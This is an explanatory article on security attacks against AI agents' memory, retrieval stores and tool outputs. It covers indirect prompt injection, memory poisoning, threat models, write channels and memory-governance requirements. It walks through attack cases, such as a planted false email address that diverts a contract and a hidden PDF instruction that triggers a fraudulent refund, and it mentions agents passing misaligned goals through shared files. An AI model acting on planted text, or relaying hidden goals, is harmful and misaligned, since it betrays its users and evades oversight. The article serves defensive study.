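# Attacks on the Memory, Stored Data and Tool Outputs of AI Agents

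## What an agent stores and how an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on the results. It may search the web, read a mailbox, run code or query a database, and many agents also save notes for later sessions. Much of the text an agent reads comes from people other than its user, such as email senders, website owners and whoever last edited a shared document. Anyone who can influence that text can influence what the agent does, without needing a password or messaging the agent directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text steers the agent while the agent is reading it. In memory poisoning, the agent saves something that serves the attacker and relies on it later, perhaps long after the original text is gone.

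### The agent loop

The software around the model runs a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines standing instructions and the user's request into one text, the prompt, converts it into tokens (numbered fragments of text) and sends these to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, *How the agent loop works*, describes the same cycle with an example. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests, and the agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports back.

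The appending matters for security. The model works only from its context window, which is all the text it reads when it produces its next step. That window accumulates the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the tool definitions, the conversation so far and every tool output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so a web page that the agent fetched at the third step is still in the context window at the thirtieth.

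It stays there until the window fills up, which can happen during a long task with hundreds of tool calls. Agents deal with this through compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Its early version asked the model for a written summary. The current one also keeps an encrypted item, which the user cannot read, to preserve what Bolin calls the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction. A summary can lose a user's early warning and keep a claim from an untrusted source. Anthropic sensibly advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software loads with every request, but any text an attacker gets into that file will also be loaded every time.

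### Facts, experiences and procedures

An agent's long-term memory is what it saves and can use in later sessions. As Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, a larger context window improves recall within a session, but its contents don't automatically carry over to the next one.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as preferences, company policies or a client's deadline. Experience memory records past tasks and their outcomes so that the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable sets of instructions, often called skills, which the agent loads and follows for matching tasks. Terminology in this field is unsettled. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and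 colleagues, 2025) also lists three kinds, but they are factual, experiential and working memory, the last being the workspace for a single task. Dash and colleagues' division is more useful for security because procedures directly control what the agent does. The agent will take a bad step every time it follows the procedure containing it, whereas a false fact does harm only when a decision depends on it.

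How an agent turns an experience into a memory entry depends on its design. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes agents that store an incoming email as a summary, a list of extracted facts, a record of useful steps, or word for word, then tag the entry and link it to related ones. In some products, the model saves entries itself by calling a memory tool; in others, a separate program called the memory manager monitors the conversation and selects what to save. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) notes that a memory manager may save entries only after the conversation has moved on, so an immediate check would miss them. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes into long-term memory, or write channels, including compaction.

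### Retrieval

A useful store soon outgrows the context window, so the system has to choose which entries the model will read. It usually picks those most similar to the current request. A small auxiliary model turns the request and each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Texts on similar subjects have arrows pointing in similar directions, so the system measures the angle between the request and each entry and places the closest few, the "top *k*", in the context window. Other systems match keywords or follow links in a graph, and some combine methods. Not all agents select entries for every request. Dash and colleagues describe one, Hermes, that copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, and another, OpenClaw, that consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

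Similarity measures whether an entry is on the subject, not whether it is true, how old it is or who wrote it. A false statement about a client's deadline is as close to a question about that deadline as the true one is. Lin and colleagues add that retrieval is not a neutral lookup, because the entries it leaves out cannot correct the ones it returns.

The same machinery serves retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Hu and colleagues explain that classical RAG uses a fixed collection maintained by someone else, whereas an agent's memory grows out of its own activity. They acknowledge that the boundary has blurred, because the two share indexes and search methods and document collections have become more dynamic. For an attacker, the main difference is how to get malicious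 text into the store. Poisoning a document collection requires adding a document to it, but an attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory just by getting the agent to read the text once, because the agent writes to its memory itself.

### A store, a write function and a retrieval function

Dash and colleagues reduce all this to a triple (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the persistent store. *W*, the write function, takes the current context and yields an update to the store. *R*, the retrieval function, takes a query and returns some subset of the stored entries. Pulipaka and colleagues write out how the pieces work across two sessions. Let the user's input in the earlier session be *U* = (*q*, *d*), where *q* is the request and *d* is outside material that comes with it, such as a document or a web page. After that session the store becomes

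*S′* = *S* ∪ *W*(*U*, *S*)

and in a later session, with a new input *U′*, the model *G* produces the response

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *S′*)).

An outside attacker controls only *d*, which does not appear in the second line. It affects *y* only through *S′*, so deleting the document after the first session does not change *y*. No term records whether an entry came from *q*, the user's own words, or from *d*. To track this, a system must keep a separate record, usually called provenance.

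Real systems do more than add entries to memory, so the union sign is a simplification. Hu and colleagues include a further operation, evolution, that merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries that seem useless. This process may remove a poisoned entry, but Lin and colleagues observe that when a system distils such an entry into a general lesson, the lesson can gain both retrieval priority and apparent authority.

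### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

All of this is dangerous largely because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a sentence in somebody's email. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), which proposes a tagging scheme to help with this, states that a language model passes every token in its context window through the same attention mechanism (the operation by which each token draws information from the others), with no built-in distinction between commands, data and background.

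Engineers have solved this problem in earlier systems by separating data from commands. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a person could command the switch by whistling into the receiver. Moving the signals to a separate channel ended this attack. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database never interprets a supplied value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025), David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defence, because a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model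 an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

Developers do label parts of the input stream. Codex, for example, assigns a role to each item of its initial prompt and ranks system above developer and developer above user. But the model receives these labels as more input to weigh, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) attributes the weakness to models inferring who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

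Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the point a mathematical form. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, the odds being even beforehand. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

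where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. At the input layer they certainly overlap, since the word "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a spam email. So *P* is above zero, and perfect sorting is impossible. From this and two further steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared processing can guarantee that control decisions, among them decisions to write to memory, stay unaffected by the way an attacker encodes the text.

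This conclusion has three limits. For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in position and context, the overlap is a plausible assumption that the argument does not prove. The theorem also shows only that the error rate is above zero and does not give its size, which may be very small. It does not apply to designs that keep the two kinds of text apart by construction, such as one where a separate program outside the model decides which tool calls and memory writes go through.

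Even a perfect label of origin would not settle how an agent should treat a message. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, argue that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data. In their example, a company forbids its agent to share project details with outsiders, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new mail, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to answer new mail, the same question becomes a request that the agent is supposed to handle, and it conflicts with the company's rule. The telephone analogy fails here because an email assistant, unlike a telephone switch, has to let the content of some messages affect its actions to be useful.

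### Three kinds of attack

The attacks differ in who supplies the text, when it takes effect, and whether it must still be in the context window then.

| Attack | Who supplies the text | When it takes effect | Must the original text still be present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-facing prompt injection | The person using the agent, through its own input channel | In the same session | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through a tool output or other content the agent reads | While the agent works with that content | Yes |
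| Memory poisoning | Usually a third party, sometimes a user of the agent | When the agent later retrieves and relies on the saved entry | No |

Dash and colleagues emphasise the last column. An injected instruction has to be in the active context each time it is to work, whereas a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a 2026 post from the software-security organisation OWASP, distinguishes an agent that processes untrusted input from one that "carries it forward". *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes gaps of weeks or months between a poisoned write and its effect. A monitor that examines one exchange at a time therefore never examines the write and its effect together. Lin and colleagues add that a single exchange may be the wrong unit to examine in any case, since a cluster of slightly slanted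 memories can shift an agent's behaviour even if no single entry would trip a filter.

Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, so a single incident can be both. Poisoned entries often arrive through tool outputs. For example, a web page that tells an agent to save something is an indirect injection. The agent first writes the entry to memory, and the attack becomes memory poisoning when that entry is retrieved in another session. Some memory poisoning involves no injected instruction. The attacker states something false, and the agent saves it because it looks worth keeping.

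### Saving, retrieval and use

A poisoned memory does harm only if the system saves the attacker's content, a later session retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues write these as three separate conditions. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the system saves the content. The retrieval rate counts only saved entries, and the usage rate counts only sessions that retrieved the entry. If all three rates come from the same set of attempts, their product is the end-to-end rate. Hypothetical rates of 90, 50 and 60 per cent, for example, give an end-to-end rate of 27 per cent, so an attack can have a high rate at one stage and a much lower rate overall. Researchers also define these terms differently. Dash and colleagues count a "retrieval success" only when the retrieved entry influences the agent, so their measure covers both retrieval and use.

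Torres and colleagues illustrate the chain with an assistant that watches its user's inbox. Someone emails the user to say that a colleague's address has changed. The message looks ordinary and need not contain a command or a suspicious link. The assistant processes it like any other incoming mail and saves an entry with the colleague's new address, possibly while the user is away. If the assistant saves summaries, the entry may also present the new address as a fact, even though the email only claimed that the address had changed. At this stage the entry has only been saved, and no one has been harmed.

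Some weeks later the user asks the assistant to send that colleague a draft contract. The system places the stored entry in the context window because it closely matches the request: both concern the colleague and an email. The assistant then calls its mail tool with the address from the entry, sends the contract to the attacker, and tells the user that the message has been sent.

The attack could have failed at any stage. The summary might have left out the address, an older entry with the correct address might have ranked higher, or the model might have noticed two addresses for one person and asked which to use. But a check that looks only for bad behaviour would find little evidence of the attack, because the memory is meant to keep contact details current and the user asked the assistant to email the colleague. The only suspicious fact is that the new address came from an unverified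 email rather than from the colleague or the user. Unless the assistant recorded that source when it saved the entry, neither the model nor the user can see it when the assistant sends the contract.

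## Threat models: what the attacker is assumed to control

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see, what they can change and what they want. An attack's success rate means little without one, because an attack that nearly always works for someone who can edit an agent's database may be useless to someone who can only send the agent an email. Lin and colleagues group published attacks on memory by the attacker's access, and caution that success rates in different papers are not directly comparable.

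An attacker's access ranges from writing directly to the agent's data store to leaving text where the agent might read it. Tool operators and members of a group of agents are hard to place on this scale because what they can do depends on how the developer built the system.

### Writing to the store

The most powerful attacker can add entries directly to the memory or document collection. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assume this in AgentPoison, an early attack on agent memory. Their attacker inserts a small number of entries and knows which embedding model the system uses for retrieval, although they found that the attack carries over to other embedding models. Somebody must also get a particular trigger phrase into a request, because the poisoned entries are meant to surface only when the request contains that phrase.

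Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have such access if a third party hosts the store, or if the agent relies on a source that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia. The Wikipedia case is convincing for document collections, provided the edit survives until the system copies the page. But it is not evidence that an outsider could write to an agent's own memory, which usually requires administrative rights. According to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, developers can read and edit individual entries through a web console or a programming interface. An employee with those rights, or anyone who steals the employee's key, can write to the store directly.

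### Sharing an agent with the victim

The attacker in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an ordinary user who can send requests and read the answers but has no direct access to the memory store or anyone else's requests. The attack, MINJA, requires a memory bank shared by all users, so that the agent may then retrieve its record of the attacker's exchange as an example for handling another person's request. In the paper's medical scenario, a query about one patient leads the agent to look up a different patient's prescription. The agents considered use feedback from the user to decide whether to keep a record, so the attacker provides the feedback on their own exchanges.

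*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes nearly the same attacker, limited only by caps on requests. The attack resembles user-facing prompt injection, except that it affects other people. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that one person's exchanges with such an agent can affect its answers to every later user.

Some commercial products now have shared memory. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced an agent for the workplace chat service Slack that takes tasks from anyone in a channel. The agent keeps notes by channel rather than by person, and anyone in the channel can save, read and correct them, according to Anthropic's product documentation. It can also save workspace notes from any public channel, which it reads in every channel, including private ones. Someone in a public channel could therefore influence what the agent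 reads in a private channel they cannot enter.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also cites medical assistants that summarise consultations into records for several clinicians. This example is weaker because a shared clinical record works as agent memory only if an agent later reads it for its own tasks.

### One document, email or web page

The attacker in Pulipaka and colleagues' model controls one piece of outside material, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. They cannot see the model's weights, the system prompt or the memory's contents, and they take no part in the later session. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the likely subject of the later request but not its wording. Torres and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they know about the victim. Employees,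 contractors and vendors know colleagues' names and current projects, which makes their messages more convincing, whereas strangers have only public sources such as company websites.

These assumptions hold for almost any agent that reads a mailbox or browses the web, and for coding agents, which read other people's repositories. A co-lead of OWASP's work on memory poisoning reports that Cisco researchers used a routine developer workflow to plant a persistent injection in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker's chances still depend on the medium. An email sender can choose the victim, and the assistant that Torres and colleagues describe processes new mail without waiting for a request. A website owner has to wait for the agent to visit. Neither will necessarily find out whether the agent saved anything.

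### Tools and fellow agents

An attacker may control a single tool result or the whole tool. The sender of an email controls one result that a legitimate mail tool returns. The operator of a malicious tool controls every result, can change the results from call to call, and sees whatever data the agent sends. The operator may also write the tool's description, which agents usually load before making any calls. A developer can avoid malicious operators by using only in-house tools, but those tools may still fetch text that outsiders wrote.

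*PLANT, PERSIST, TRIGGER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can alter what a tool returns, for example through a malicious web page. By its definition, the attack must do no harm during the request that brings in the malicious content and must achieve its aim during a later one. Between the two requests, the content may sit in the conversation history, in memory or in a skill. The paper also cites research on poisoned collections of third-party skills, where the attacker supplies the procedure ready-made and does not have to induce the agent to write it.

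An attacker inside a group of agents controls one member, or has already poisoned one, and can read and write whatever that agent can. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of group chats in AutoGen, a framework for building such groups. The participants share one conversation history, so a single poisoned message reaches all of them. If they also share storage, a tool output that one agent saves can become memory for the rest. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name, also treats messages between agents as a way to get content into memory.

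Companies already offer memory that several agents share. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a production service that stores memory for fleets of cooperating agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes shared stores in which agents can have different permissions. An agent with read-only access can be attacked through a poisoned store but cannot add poisoned entries to it.

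An agent in a group can be hostile without an outsider controlling it. Lin and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers used system prompts to give agents misaligned goals. The agents could record those goals for a later agent to pursue, and when the researchers disabled the memory interface, some passed the goals on through shared files.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues study how an attacker's text gets into memory, which its source alone does not determine. They assume the attacker controls outside content but knows neither the model nor what the memory store contains. Leaving out shared stores and attackers who can act as users, they identify four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what determines the content written.

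| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to save something | The instruction itself |
| Standing save policy | Any content the agent meets during a task | The model's judgement of whether the content fits a policy in the system prompt |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
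| Experience turned into procedure | Something about the agent's own work, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The model's judgement that the work is worth repeating |

The explicit-instruction channel lets users ask an agent to remember things. It becomes dangerous when the agent obeys the same kind of request from a web page. In the other three channels, the model infers what to save, so the attacker has to make the content seem worth keeping. Compaction belongs on the list only for agents that save the summary to long-term memory. If the summary only replaces the history in the current session, its effects end with that session.

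Dash and colleagues classify memory-write channels by what triggers the write, regardless of the kind of memory it produces. If a user asks the agent to turn a finished task into a skill, the channel is explicit instruction. If the agent does so unprompted because the task went well, the channel is experience turned into procedure. Of the two agents they tested, Hermes has all four channels and OpenClaw lacks this last one.

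### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues attribute the danger in these channels to nine weaknesses, grouped by where they arise. Two are in the model. First, it confuses instructions with data, so if a document contains a request to save something, the model may follow it. Second, when its context window holds text from several sources, it loses track of which source a statement came from, and may then give a stranger's claim as much weight as the user's.

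Two more weaknesses come from the prompts that developers write. Save policies are often vague, with instructions to keep whatever is "relevant" or "important", and harmful content can meet that standard. Compaction prompts typically include no instruction to treat trusted and untrusted sources differently.

The remaining five lie in the system around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the write.
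- Text from every source shares one context window.
- Outside text helps to fill that window, so an attacker can influence when compaction happens.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent stores it.
- An agent that refines its own skills treats each run without errors as confirmation, so it may keep a malicious step and build later steps around it.

The nine faults are related. Dash and colleagues describe the failure to inspect skills as the same fault as the failure to check entries, but in another kind of memory. The shared context window is much of the reason the model confuses its sources. The grouping is more useful as a guide to who could fix each fault. A developer can rewrite a vague policy in an afternoon and can add a check before each write without changing the model, but cannot make the model reliably identify where a piece of text came from.

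### Commands and plausible facts

Dash and colleagues also classify attacks by whether the text contains a pattern that a detector could recognise. Strong-signal content looks like a command, such as an instruction on a web page for the agent to remember that its user prefers to skip a security check. Weak-signal content looks like ordinary information, such as a statement in a network guide that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain address.

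"Strong" and "weak" describe how visible the content is, and a weak-signal entry can do just as much damage as a strong-signal one. A filter that searches for commands would find little in the network guide. To reject the guide, the system would have to know that the address is wrong or that the guide's author has no authority over password policy. In Dash and colleagues' tests, filters built for prompt injection detected weak-signal content less often than strong-signal content.

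The distinction between the two is sometimes unclear. In a repetition attack, the attacker states one claim several times so that compaction treats it as important. Dash and colleagues class this as strong-signal, but a repeated claim need not contain a command, and their dataset includes a "moderate" grade between strong and weak. A command can also look normal. One case in the *MemPoison* benchmark is an instruction to copy a certain address on monthly financial reports. Many offices have similar rules, and the wording doesn't reveal that the address belongs to an attacker. The benchmark classes such entries as harder to stop than openly harmful ones, because they seem neutral until the relevant task comes up.

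### What attackers want

Torres and colleagues list four goals an attacker may have. The attacker may plant false information so that the agent gives wrong answers or takes unintended actions. They may want the agent to disclose the user's private information. They may plant an instruction that makes the agent secretly send information about the user's activities to an outside party. They may also want the agent to do things outside its job, such as changing settings when it is only meant to summarise mail. One attack can serve several of these goals. For example, the false email address that diverts a draft contract is planted false information that also causes the agent to disclose the contract.

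Other lists of attacker goals are more specific. Dash and colleagues include stealing login details, bypassing identity checks and slanting recommendations. Slanting recommendations might appeal even to companies that would not steal passwords. Li and colleagues add harm in the physical world, such as unsafe actions by connected devices. Some attackers also want to stay unnoticed. Chen and colleagues require the agent to behave normally whenever the trigger phrase is absent, which makes the attack harder to discover through everyday use.

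### Which attackers are realistic?

Torres and colleagues call the threat models behind AgentPoison and MINJA "impractical". They argue that the attacker needs direct access to either the memory store or the agent, and would have to obtain the user's credentials to get it. The objection is fair for the system they study, a personal assistant with one user, a secure account and a store that outsiders cannot tamper with. Someone who could log in as that user could give the agent orders directly instead of poisoning its memory, although a poisoned memory might remain after the user changes the password.

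This claim is wrong in general, because users of a shared agent log in as themselves. With Claude Tag, a channel member can change the channel's memory without anyone else's password. Membership can also be broad, since anyone can join a public channel in most Slack workspaces, according to an Anthropic warning quoted by the security company Tenable. Torres and colleagues include employees and contractors among their attackers but allow them only to send disguised messages. An employee who shares a channel with such an agent has the direct interaction that Torres and colleagues dismiss.

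Insiders run a greater risk of getting caught. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that administrators can restrict the agent to particular people and that the system records memory writes. But if an attacker takes over a colleague's account, the record may point to the colleague.

It is harder to justify assuming that an outsider can write directly to the store. The assumption is reasonable for administrators and for sources that the public can edit, and it could also hold where the separation between users fails. The tests in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found one such failure in MemClaw, since fixed, in which requests for an entry by its identifier could cross the boundaries between groups within a customer's account. The flaw affected reading, so it did not let anyone poison the store, but it is a reason not to assume strict isolation.

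An attack can require very little access and still depend on an unrealistic memory system. Wang and colleagues object that earlier attacks, including MINJA, assume the agent stores what users type more or less directly, whereas many memory systems extract a few facts and rewrite them. Torres and colleagues criticise Zombie Agents, an attack through web pages, because it needs the agent to store the same content hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

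A threat model can establish that a path exists, but a path may be open and still lead nowhere. Pluto Security, another security company, found that by default anyone in a connected workspace can call on Claude Tag, yet the agent refused every prompt injection the company tried, including ones in Slack messages and code repositories. (A channel member who calmly tells the agent something false poses a different problem, since they are using the memory as Anthropic intended.)

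A threat model also cannot show how often attackers use a path, because it only describes the access they are assumed to have. The frequency depends on how many agents in use are open to that path and how many people try it. Li and colleagues' benchmark doesn't measure this either. Of its 474 base scenarios, 148 involve the compromise of an account or system and 34 involve the leaking of financial data, but those proportions reflect how the researchers built the benchmark.

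## What the surveys and industry risk lists cover

Besides knowing what an attacker controls, developers need to know where in the agent to put a defence and how to repair the damage after an attack. Several surveys from 2026 organise the research with those questions in mind, and industry bodies publish risk lists for developers. The surveys and lists categorise attacks so differently that the same incident can count as memory poisoning in one and prompt injection in another.

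### Six phases and four objectives

Lin and colleagues, who expanded their survey in November 2026, focus on long-term memory. They follow a memory entry through six phases, each with its own security question.

| Phase | What happens | Security question |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent commits content to memory | Did an authorised source supply it, or did outside text pass as the user's own? |
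| Store | The system indexes, compresses, merges and discards entries | Will a poisoned entry last, and can anyone trace it? |
| Retrieve | The system selects entries for the context window | Which entries reach the model, and which stay behind? |
| Execute | Retrieved entries shape plans and tool calls | Can an entry override what the user asked for? |
| Share and propagate | Entries pass to other agents, other users or later sessions | Does contamination escape its original setting? |
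| Forget and roll back | Someone removes entries or restores an earlier state | Do copies and summaries survive? |

Injection, retrieval and usage rates measure only the writing, retrieving and executing phases. The other phases cover what happens to an entry while it is stored, where it spreads, and whether it can be removed. The content can also change as it is written to the store. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

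The survey considers four objectives in each of the six phases. Integrity means that information, and the authority behind it, stays intact through writing and rewriting. Confidentiality means that memories are not disclosed to the wrong people, and availability means that legitimate memories remain accessible. Governance is accountable control over what the system admits, derives, reveals, restores and deletes. These objectives can conflict. An aggressive filter protects integrity but may block useful memories, and restoring a backup may bring back data that someone has since asked to erase. Lin and colleagues treat governance as a control that applies across the other three objectives, which is sensible because poor governance does harm only when one of the others fails.

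Based on their reading, they judge that work on defences is most concentrated at the retrieval phase, but their survey isn't a census. They screened more than 200 candidate papers, kept about 90, and later added papers chosen for distinct mechanisms. They did not archive their exact search terms.

### Five requirements for governing memory

Lin and colleagues derive five requirements from the lifecycle and call them Verifiable Memory Governance. Each is written as a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a memory state *M* once an evaluator has fixed the system's boundary and policies. Each entry *m* carries its source, a provenance record, a version number and a scope, which is the set of principals currently allowed to read it. A principal is a person, organisation or agent in whose name someone writes, reads or acts on data. Torres and colleagues' example of the false email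 address that diverted a draft contract helps to show what each requirement would catch.

Write authorisation requires every entry to have a known source and to have passed a check at the time of writing, *t*:

for all *m* in *M*: src(*m*) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(*m*), *m*, *t*) = 1

The symbol ⊥ stands for a missing source. The check must authenticate the source, tie it to that particular write and confirm that the policy allows it, so the agent cannot mark its own write as approved. A policy that let the assistant save contact details from any authenticated sender would still admit a false address from a hijacked account.

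Provenance visibility requires that an authorised auditor can look up where each entry came from:

for all *m* in *M*: Queryable(*m*) and LineageComplete(*m*)

The record must list the original write and every earlier version that contributed to the entry, including through summaries and merges. The record for the false address would lead back to the email. An evaluator can test whether a record is complete only on runs where the true dependencies are known.

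Principal-scoped retrieval limits what the retrieval function *R* may return to a principal π who makes a query *q*:

for all *q* and π: *R*(*q*, π, *M*) ⊆ {*m* in *M* : π in scope(*m*)}

This stops one customer from retrieving another's notes. It does not block the false address, because that address is in the user's own memory. The predicate also applies only where retrieval returns whole entries, so a summary compiled from many entries needs a separate check.

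Rollbackability requires the system to be able to restore earlier states of the memory:

for all *t*₀ in *T*: *L*(rollback(*M*, *t*₀)) = *P*(*L*(*M*₀))

*T* is the set of recovery points that the system has kept and may still use, and *M*₀ is the memory as it stood at *t*₀. *L* selects the live memory that the agent reads from, and *P* applies today's deletions and access rules to it. Restoring last month's memory therefore must not bring back what a user deleted last week. But the predicate does not guarantee a clean state, because even a perfect rollback will restore the false address if it is older than every recovery point and nobody has ordered its deletion.

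Verified forgetting sets a limit ε on how often a deleted item *X* may resurface:

for all *X* due for deletion: Pr[Expose(*q*, *F*(*M*)) = 1] ≤ ε

*F* is the deletion operation, and *q* is a probing query drawn from a distribution the evaluator has declared. Expose equals 1 if the probe recovers *X* through any channel open to the tester. The limit applies to a probability, which a finite set of probes can only estimate for the channels and questions tried. The evaluator must fix ε beforehand. The evaluator must also show that the item was in memory or recoverable before deletion, because otherwise the test would pass for something the agent never stored.

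A system meets the standard if all five predicates hold at once. An agent that saved nothing would pass the first three automatically, so Lin and colleagues add a test of usefulness. On tasks that depend on memory, the agent must reach a minimum score set higher than its score with the relevant memory turned off. A system that passes everything could still send the contract to the attacker, because the requirements govern only the memory. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that acting on a stored value also requires checking its factual basis and the agent's permission to act.

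Lin and colleagues only propose these requirements. They suggest measures for each one, such as the share of entries traceable to a source event, but do not score any system on them. They do compare the published descriptions of two memory systems, Mem0 and MemOS. The description of Mem0 leaves write authorisation and rollback unspecified, while that of MemOS includes provenance records, access scopes, snapshots and rollback. The requirements resemble the features of MemOS, which is unsurprising because seven of the survey's eight authors list an affiliation with MemTensor, a Shanghai company that builds memory systems, and some of them also worked on MemOS. Lin and colleagues disclose the shared authorship and state that the MemOS features still need testing under attack.

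### Three other ways to divide the field

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers: the underlying model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, third-party components and governance. It also sorts attacks into four classes by the delay between planting and harm. In the first three, the harm comes within one model call, later in the same session, or in a later session after a write to memory. The fourth covers delays not limited by session boundaries, such as those of a backdoor in the model's weights or gradual drift in behaviour.

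Chu sorted 116 papers into this grid, placing some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Of these, 105 (73 per cent) concern harm within a single call or session, and only six concern the memory layer across sessions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) also finds research concentrated on attacks with fairly immediate effects. Chu coded the papers alone and does not claim that any cell is accurate to better than one paper, a large margin for a cell of six.

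Chu mainly concludes that researchers neglect the most severe threats, which Chu locates in the top three layers (coordination, third-party components and governance) over the two longest delays, a region with only nine placements. But Chu asserts their severity without measuring it, and one of the examples, the corruption of long-term memory, belongs to the memory layer, outside that region. Chu also found that none of the ten security benchmarks reviewed tested attacks across sessions. This is now out of date, because the search ended in April 2026 and Lin and colleagues describe later benchmarks that do test them, including MemSecBench and MemoryDojo.

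Chu also offers a theorem that a defence examining only one layer cannot detect an attack whose content appears only in another. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it has little bearing on memory poisoning, where the text often passes through several layers. In Chu's own example, a customer attaches a PDF with a hidden instruction to a support ticket. The agent saves the instruction, and six weeks later it approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. A filter on incoming documents might have caught the text before it reached the memory. The survey's biggest omission is recovery, since none of its 15 classes of defence consists of deleting a poisoned entry or restoring an earlier version of the memory.

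*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) covers privacy. It starts from the places where an agent meets sensitive data, which are databases, files, document collections, tools, memory, and messages between agents. It then lists six kinds of disclosure and four causes: prompt injection, memory poisoning, excessive permissions and a compromised fellow agent. In this scheme, memory both holds private data and gives attackers a way to reach data held elsewhere. Of the mechanisms surveyed, only information-flow control (labelling data and restricting where it may go) covers both leaks that build up over many steps and inferences drawn across a session. None deletes data already written to memory. That gap has narrowed since the paper came out in June 2026, and Lin and colleagues cite several newer deletion methods.

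Lahjouji and Colaco study disclosure, so they leave out attacks that do harm without revealing anything, such as a planted preference for one company's products. They also rate poisoning an unlikely cause of policy and consent violations, which is questionable. That category includes sending the right data to the wrong recipient, which is what happened when a poisoned memory diverted the contract.

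*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of stored material, including skills, workflows and updates to the model itself, and draws on 683 papers. Its framework, SAVER, tracks a piece of information as it changes form. For each change, it records what holds the information, what operation the agent performed on it, which safety property failed, where the failure became visible, and what response could contain or repair it. The paper gives the example of the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more", which on a web page is a stranger's claim. The same sentence affects how the agent treats that user if it is saved as a preference, and can affect many later tasks if it becomes part of a workflow rule.

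From this, Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that permission to store something and permission to act on it should be separate. For instance, an assistant could keep the colleague's new address as something an email claimed, without being allowed to send documents there. They also point out that true memories can do harm. In one benchmark they cite, accurate personal details weakened a model's safeguards by making a harmful request seem legitimate, a case that a scheme built around attackers would miss.

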